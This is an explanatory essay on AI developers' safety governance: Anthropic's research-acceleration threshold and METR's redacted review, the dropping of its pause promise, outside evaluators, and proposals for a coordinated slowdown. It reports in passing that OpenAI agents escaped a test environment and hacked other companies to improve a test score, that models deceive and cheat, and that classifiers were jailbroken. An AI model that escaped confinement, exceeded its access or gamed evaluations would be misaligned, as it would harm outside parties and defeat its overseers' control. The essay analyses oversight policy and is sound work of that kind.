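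Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it was not relying on what it had observed in its current models.

A trigger based partly on what a company expects lets it act before it has proof, which is useful when the proof might arrive too late. But it makes it hard to show the company should have acted sooner, because outsiders don't know what it expected. METR thought Anthropic might have passed the threshold by mid-July, nearly four months before the company said so. At twice the earlier speed, about eight months' worth of progress happens in four months.

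Anthropic did eventually find against itself, which it might not have done if it had interpreted every ambiguity in its favour. The filing may have helped, since investors can sue over misleading statements in such documents. A company not about to sell shares to the public would have had less reason to be candid.

#### The missing evidence

Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

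Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it points to a special difficulty with this trigger. The best proof that a company has found a way to speed up its research may be a description of the method, which rivals could use to speed up too. Publishing it might add to the acceleration that the threshold is meant to warn of.

Full access would not have settled everything either. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Some facts were observable but not verifiable, while others were unclear even to the people who had the data.

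### Who can check, and who can stop them?

Several arrangements could make a trigger easier to apply. They differ in what outsiders can verify and in who can stop them from verifying it.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can verify | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing power | How much computing power trained the model | The developer, if it alone keeps the records |
| Dated review | That the review took place on time | The developer, if it set the date itself |
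| Outside panel | What the panel decided | Whoever appoints the panel or controls what it sees |
| Embedded evaluators | What the evaluators concluded from internal evidence | The developer, through redactions, delays or limits on access |

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to make that case itself; regulators don't have to prove the model is dangerous. However, measuring computing power can miss the change that matters. At Anthropic, progress accelerated for reasons other than faster growth in computing power, so a limit based on that growth would have given no warning.

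A review on a fixed date is even simpler, because anyone can tell when it is due. It prevents a developer from postponing an awkward question indefinitely. But a company can publish on time and still reach the wrong conclusion, as METR thought Anthropic had come close to doing in August. Reviews every six months may also be too infrequent. If progress doubles in speed, each review has to cover a year's worth of change at the old pace, and staff may have been using a new model internally for much of the time between reviews.

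An outside panel could decide the unclear cases that would otherwise fall to the developer. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton studied a similar arrangement for loans in 1992. The borrower runs the business until a payment is missed, and then control passes to the lender. A court can verify a missed payment, so it can trigger the transfer even though it doesn't prove that the business is failing. Similarly, an alarm from a test could give the panel the right to decide whether to pause, instead of forcing a pause automatically.

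In the false-alarm example, pausing after all 270 alarms costs 2,160. If a panel could find out whether each alarm was justified at a cost of 2 per case, the investigations would cost 540 and the 90 justified pauses 720, for a total of 1,260. That saving depends on the panel being right and the developer obeying it. When nobody can establish the truth, a panel can at least weigh the uncertainty without a financial interest in the answer.

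#### Evaluators inside the company

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on that report alone, and was written under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers had no guarantee that an unfavourable review would have been published.

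In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. It also wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they evaluate. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

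These agreements let outsiders learn what an independent group concluded from some of the data they can't see themselves. METR can also disclose that a company has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. But the developer still owns the models and the data and can decline to renew an agreement, so an evaluator that expects to need access next year may word its findings more cautiously than one with a legal right to access.

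In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so checking companies' claims is not yet the most useful task. She would have investigators produce and publish far more evidence, so that readers can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluators' judgement. Developers could then copy each other's safety methods, and outside scientists, who gain much less from going fast than developers do, could help set standards. Readers could also tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one.

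The redactions in November show how much a company can limit this when its consent is required. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without making it public. The company could then no longer block the inquiry, but legislators would need technical help to interpret the evidence and would have to keep it from leaking to rivals.

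### Retroactive if-then commitments

Developers usually write their triggers with some idea of what their next model can do, and can revise the wording as that model approaches. To avoid this, a proposal for retroactive if-then commitments would have companies act as though they had made their pledges several years ago. A pledge from 2020, for example, might have required a pause if an AI model behaved in ways that looked deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close. Under the proposal, companies should now pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have fully implemented them.

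Supporters of the idea accept that people can dispute whether a model has reached each milestone. They think this matters little, because a developer should pause when a model looks potentially dangerous, without waiting to be certain. The false-alarm example partly supports them, because with the losses it assumes, pausing is right whenever the chance of danger is above 8 percent.

Nobody actually promised in 2020 to pause at these triggers, so nobody relied on such a promise, and a company that ignores the triggers does not lose the trust it would lose by breaking a real promise. People who choose the triggers today also know which ones models have already reached, so someone who wants a pause can pick those. Some triggers that seemed sensible in 2020 might have turned out to be poor signs of danger, and holding companies to them would ignore what researchers have learned since. The pause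 would also be hard to end if researchers must all agree on the safeguards, because any one of them could prolong it.

A developer could get some of the same benefit for its future models with a real promise. Before training a model, it could publish the results that would make it pause and have an outside body keep a dated copy. It could still change its mind later, but everyone could see what it had changed.

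## Why did Anthropic give up its promise to pause?

Anthropic published a promise of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It changed the wording several times before removing the promise to pause in February 2026. Every version of the policy is public, and people who wrote or relied on it have since argued at length about the decision.

### The promise and its escape clauses

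The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Once a model could do certain things, such as help someone produce a biological weapon, Anthropic needed a matching level of protection against misuse and theft. If it could not provide that protection in time, it would pause training or delay release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that many others modelled theirs on it.

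The promise had an escape clause from the start. Under the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example given was a case where a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it.

Under Version 2, of October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and if that developer's conduct posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. These conditions were much easier to meet than the earlier exception for emergencies, because a careless rival is part of ordinary competition and much more likely than an imminent catastrophe. Williams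 and Freund note that the clause was in a footnote.

Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, and it made several smaller changes before it gave up the promise to pause. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good, but each change relaxed a fixed requirement that had become inconvenient.

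### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general duty to pause |
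| Protection against chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or stronger |
| Protection of model weights against state-backed hackers | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the industry |
| Plans for future safeguards | Required levels, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of specific goals, which are not binding |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |

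The Risk Reports must explain why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. If the company's case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create much the same risk anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outside review is required only if a model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could double the pace of AI progress, and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

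Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race that includes a careless competitor. Meeting its threshold for accelerated research, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, did not by itself oblige it to delay anything.

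Williams and Freund point out that the default has also changed. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters because Anthropic expects that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either condition is met, and in those cases the weaker safeguards now stay in place, where previously the stronger ones would have.

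Anthropic partly answered the critics in later versions. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover. This gives outsiders some idea of its intentions, but Anthropic could consider pausing and decide against it without breaking its word.

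### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave its official reasons when it announced version 3.0. It had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act once models reached the policy's thresholds. But it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which left it with a weak case. American politics had meanwhile turned against regulation. Anthropic also expected that the safeguards for later levels would be very hard for one company to provide alone. It cited a RAND report that found nobody could yet achieve the highest standard of security for model weights, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

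Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet. It decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

#### A pause was never the main goal

The fullest defence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he and METR first hoped to use such policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a long voluntary pause was not a core goal, and METR's first description of such policies included an escape clause for competition.

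A forum commenter pointed out that the if-then commitments in Karnofsky's 2024 paper do include delays. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected them to work mainly through government policy, which fits the paper's doubts about voluntary pledges.

#### Costly triggers distort the tests

Karnofsky's second argument is that the old policy had put pressure on Anthropic's own risk assessments. If Anthropic had concluded that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which he thought could be extremely damaging to the company while doing the public little good. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

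Anthropic's published decisions show that such pressure could have influenced its judgements. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

The forum critic aysja drew the opposite lesson, arguing that a company that feels pressure to understate risk because a pause would hurt it may not be able to govern itself. Removing the promise also leaves the company free to release a model it admits is dangerous. Karnofsky replied that everyone feels pressure to avoid admitting mistakes, and that this doesn't necessarily mean a company is badly run. Both have a point. A lighter penalty for admitting danger should make the Risk Reports more honest, but it also makes a report of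 danger less likely to stop a release.

#### The grey zone

Karnofsky also argues that there is a wide "grey zone" between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping people build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such studies take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time the results arrive.

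The old policy would have required sacrifices near the start of this zone, when a company could not yet convince anyone else. Karnofsky expected governments and competitors to see a pause at that point as a false alarm. He still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he does not trust himself to define them in advance.

#### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky's main evidence that company policies can work is Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving help it should refuse. To meet the ASL-3 standard, researchers built classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Other staff had to fit these into the company's products, limit the cost and the false alarms, decide which customers could have exemptions, and get partner companies to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic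 would not have achieved this without something very like the policy, but he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

People also dispute how much the classifiers achieved. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that anyone could get past them with about ten hours' work. His example turned out to involve a chemical weapon, which the protections did not cover. But the team behind that example later got past the biological protections too, with about 40 hours' work, and reported the method so that Anthropic could fix the flaw. The classifiers have probably made misuse slower and easier to detect, but not impossible.

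Karnofsky calls the results on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. But staff disagreed about which thieves the standard was meant to stop, and the company may have neglected less glamorous security work. The levels above ASL-3 did not motivate people in the same way. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements in that time without a pause that could last for years. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

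He concluded that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. A runner gets a better time by trying for a personal record than for a world record. The Roadmap follows this principle, and he expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to replace the threat of a pause.

Some early evidence supports this. Anthropic set a goal of matching the combined participants in its public reward scheme at finding jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and nothing suggests that meeting the goal delayed a product. The work on jailbreaks took place under the old policy, when ASL-3 was a condition for releasing some models. Karnofsky thinks the shared goal motivated staff more than the threat of a pause did, but one company's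 experience cannot separate the two effects.

### Was the promise binding?

Under the policy's text, Anthropic could get out of its promise by using the escape clause or revising the policy, but its staff often made the promise sound firmer. In one online exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the exchange as evidence that the company presented the policy as a real constraint. Hubinger says he was explaining what the text required, not promising that it would never change.

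Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He thought this level of security was unachievable, and says they dismissed his doubts.

People inside the company accept much of this. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, another employee, acknowledges that the first version and many staff statements made the commitments seem far more binding than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement, including on his own part, and accepts that the policy helped to recruit people who cared about safety. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of those promises.

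The promise was therefore not formally binding, but many informed people reasonably expected Anthropic to keep it. The order of events resembles the earlier example of the pause, in which a developer gains trust first and faces the burden of its pledge later. Anthropic gained goodwill and recruits while the demanding requirements were still in the future. Unlike the developer in the example, it withdrew its promise before a trigger had clearly been met. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for this, since breaking the promise openly was better than breaking it quietly just before a release.

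### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Williams and Freund consider three options that Anthropic had:

1. It could have kept the promise and paused when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would then have fallen behind its rivals and, in its own view, lost its ability to do useful safety research.
2. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came. This would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, even when they added a lot.
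3. It could drop the promise, explain why, and introduce other measures.

They prefer the third, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They disliked the new policy at first but became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They still expect the policy to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. They think whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

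The three options leave out a smaller promise that Anthropic could have kept. Williams and Freund suggest examples, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for the safety goals, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability. Karnofsky's objections apply mainly to open-ended pauses whose conditions nobody can define well, and are much weaker against promises like these.

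#### What would a lone pause achieve?

The strongest argument for dropping the promise is that a pause by one company might not prevent the harm. In the earlier example, the developer loses 8 by pausing, and a dangerous model does harm of 100. If there is a 10 percent chance that its model is dangerous, the expected harm from releasing it is 10, so a developer that cared about everyone's losses would pause. But if a rival might release an equally dangerous model and cause the same harm anyway, pausing is worthwhile only if there is at least an 80 percent chance that no rival will do so.

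That chance may depend on whether the company pauses. Critics argue that a leading company giving up revenue would strongly signal danger and could lead governments to act. Williams and Freund agree that it might have spurred action, and that a Risk Report admitting to high risk while defending a release would not have the same effect. Karnofsky expects the reverse in present conditions. He thinks some companies close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company that seems likely to win a race is in a better position to propose a draw.

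Nobody has tested either view with a long pause. Some critics add that Anthropic helped to create the political conditions it now cites. In a forum reply, I.M.J. McInnis argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should have been telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable, but had instead dismissed the idea in several essays. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

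Even some of the harshest critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise for its own sake. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he thought people should hold the company to account for having made the promise. He would like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but not because of a promise it now regrets.

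#### What rivals' frameworks allow

Critics also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Its two main competitors had already given themselves flexibility in how to respond to careless rivals. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

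Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser in 2025. The company presented some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic's version 3.0 is closer to this approach than to OpenAI's. It requires extra explanation and approval when Anthropic relies on its rivals' behaviour to justify a risk, but it does not promise to stay safer than a careless rival. The change therefore made Anthropic's policy more like its competitors' and removed the example of a company that had promised more.

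#### A pause without a promise

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy did not require. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, whereas *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that it had delayed the model's release and limited employees' use of it. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. He had also held back the general release of some new models because the classifiers meant to prevent misuse were not yet good enough.

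The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes wait without a promise, as Karnofsky had argued it could. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, so investors did not seem to think a short delay would do much damage. This is weak evidence about longer pauses, because investors may have been reacting to other news or expecting the delay to be brief. The six-week delay was also far shorter than the years the old policy might have required. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he now supports slowing down.

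In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. On 2 December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he still called the company's safety standards woefully inadequate.

### What did it cost in trust?

Most of the evidence is what people have said, and nobody seems to have measured how the decision affected recruitment or regulators' confidence. The loss of trust was probably largest among AI safety researchers, who had paid most attention to the promise. For some, it was the second disappointment. Several people say Anthropic employees had earlier assured them that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had no trust to lose, as he had never believed in the policy.

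Habryka thinks the promise also misled people about strategy. Some people he spoke to wanted the United States to build powerful AI before China did. When he objected that China would steal the model, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. If they had known that such security was unachievable, they might have made different plans.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main complaint was that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision to drop the promise to pause, according to The Next Web. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, both from safety researchers and from people who want AI to advance faster. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven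 Pinker. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some of them because they thought it had brought the industry closer to self-improving AI. The broken promise was only one cause of the mistrust, and perhaps not the largest.

Dropping the promise to pause has made Anthropic's new promises harder to believe. Soon after the rewrite, Thomas described the company as "committed" to reporting on its more capable internal models. Habryka objected that the right word was "intending", since Anthropic had just shown how it treated commitments, and Mowshowitz agreed. Williams and Freund expect trust to return only if the company follows its new policy. It published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, but writing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model. The delay in November may have been a bigger one, but no promise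 required it.

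## Can rival developers promise to slow down together?

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead without preventing any harm, which was a large part of the case for letting Anthropic drop its promise. A company could promise to slow down only if its rivals do. This is safer for the company because the promise would not require it to pause alone. In September 2026 the heads of four leading developers said they favoured a slower pace, but they have found it much harder to turn that agreement into promises that any of them can rely on.

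### How much trust slowing down requires

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both developers would rather slow down together than race together. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is at least as good as racing if p is at least two-thirds. They may still race because neither is confident enough that the other will slow down. Reassurance would solve this problem, since a developer that is sure its rival will slow down has no reason to race.

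Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because a few months' lead would let one company dominate the market. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from slowing, however much a company trusts its rival to slow. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the AI companies' position.

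Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity, which suggests that at least some developers are in the second situation. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. But a developer that fears losing control of its own models may gain little from racing alone, so its payoffs may be closer to those in the table.

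Having more rivals makes trust harder even with the milder payoffs. Suppose a developer has three rivals, and one of them racing is as bad as all three. If each decides independently, the developer must think each is about 87 percent likely to slow down to believe there is a two-thirds chance that all three will. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

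### A pledge that starts only when everyone has signed

The developers could remove the risk of slowing down alone by signing a pledge that binds neither until both have signed. If one signs and its rival does too, both slow down and get 4. If the rival refuses, both race and get 2, as they would have without the pledge. Signing is never worse than refusing, so neither developer needs to trust the other before it signs.

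The pledge has to take effect for everyone at once. If each company promises to slow down after the others have, they can all keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises.

A conditional pledge is also weaker evidence than an unconditional one that a company wants to slow down, because a company that expects its rivals to refuse can sign without giving anything up. In *When AI builds itself*, its June essay on AI that designs its own successors, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a forecast, and it does not specify a date, the companies involved or the length of a pause. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause needs a stated trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to judge disputes.

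#### How many signatures?

If the pledge requires every developer to sign, a single company can block it or demand special treatment for joining. If it requires only three out of four developers, the fourth can stay out and race while the others slow down. The choice between these rules depends on how quickly the company that stays out could catch up. Three companies with a year's lead over the fourth could safely slow down for some months without it, but not if it were only a month behind.

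#### What counts as slow?

Soon after the July letter, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested several definitions in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group proposed them as rules for the US government to impose, but companies could write the same terms into an agreement.

| Definition of "slow" | What outsiders would check | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
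| At least 70% of computing power runs finished models for customers, and 25% goes to published safety research | Use of computing power, and whether the research appears | Buying back data that customers made with its models |
| Only models trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models the researchers use, and for what | Describing other research as safety work |
| The risk of a permanent catastrophe stays below a limit, such as 1% a month | Outside assessors' estimates | Putting pressure on the assessors |

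Limits on computing power are the easiest to verify, and they affect every company in the same way. But they slow progress whether or not it is dangerous, and the AI Futures Project thinks too much of the delay would come in the early stages, when extra time is least useful. A risk limit targets danger directly, but the companies would have to accept someone's judgement about events that have never happened. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly may accept the rule on older models, because it has little effect if AI contributes little to research.

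#### How soon would rivals notice?

If the payoff from racing alone is 5, a signer still gains by cheating after the pledge takes effect. With no court to fine the cheater, the others can respond only by racing again. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and the agreement lasts a year. A company that keeps its word gets 4 a month, or 48 in total. One that cheats from the start gets 5 a month until the others notice and 2 a month after that, so it comes out ahead only if its cheating stays hidden for more than eight months.

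A company could also wait to cheat until the agreement is about to end, when the others have little time left to respond, so a fixed end date weakens the agreement. The agreement is also weaker if a short secret lead might be decisive, because the others could not then catch up by racing.

### The July letter and the September essay

To make such an agreement possible, the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter on 28 July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that senior executives had also signed.

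Neither the signers nor their employers promised to slow down. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that the company hoped to contribute to the tools for doing so.

The subject had become more urgent a week before the letter, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, apparently to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. On 3 September, five legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to jointly negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint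 Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

Nine days later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason he gave was that AI's growing ability to help build the next generation had greatly accelerated progress since roughly the summer. The other was that the OpenAI incident had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the whole internet.

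He also explained why he favoured a slowdown now when he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. Today's models can deceive and cheat, and researchers can study how to prevent this. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

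His plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that others can check whether they keep their safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this alone, and called on governments to require it of the other leading developers.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
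3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". By the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct but said the details needed work. The four men had agreed on an aim but had not made a pledge, which would require settling details such as the number of signers, the definition of "slow" and the checks.

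### Amodei's proposals in November

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in banks.
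- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is a milder form of the nine-month rule in the table above. Amodei wants it to prevent developers from immediately using each new model to build its successor, so that AI research doesn't accelerate out of control. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to test the idea, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total.

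The effect is small because the company's researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For example, if a new model makes research 50 percent faster, 60 days of work with the old one achieves as much as 40 days with the new one, so the wait delays the next model by only 20 days. The delay would be longer if each new model were a much bigger improvement on the last.

Anthropic promised "as an experiment" to wait 14 days, rather than 60, after the end of training before using each model that advances the frontier to work on more capable successors. The model may help with safety and security during that time. Gould and Bostock calculated that a wait of this length would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50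 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

### Who has promised what?

The table separates what each company has said it would do alone from what depends on others. Apart from Anthropic's row, it covers only the leaders' responses in September.

| Company | Would do alone | Would do if others did | Wants from governments |
|---|---|---|---|
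| Anthropic | Admit evaluators, wait 14 days, delay training its next model | Slow down or pause, if the others' slowdown is verifiable | The five elements, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI | Admit evaluators | Altman backed pacing but set no terms | Altman welcomed federal safety standards |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | Hassabis backed the direction of the plan | Nothing specific |
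| SpaceXAI | Nothing specific | Musk backed the essay | Nothing specific |

Most of what has happened since belongs in the first column. Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in evaluators, although each company keeps some control over what the evaluators publish. Anthropic has also put off training its next model, now until January at the earliest. Amodei said the delay had helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, and dozens had already done so. Amodei describes these voluntary steps as experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to end them.

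Rival AI companies do not appear to have agreed on any common limit to their pace. The nearest thing to a joint promise is the accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It includes no promise to slow down, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, it also creates no legally binding rules, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

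### Should the companies go first?

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, responded to the September essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that this was either an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect the companies from competition.

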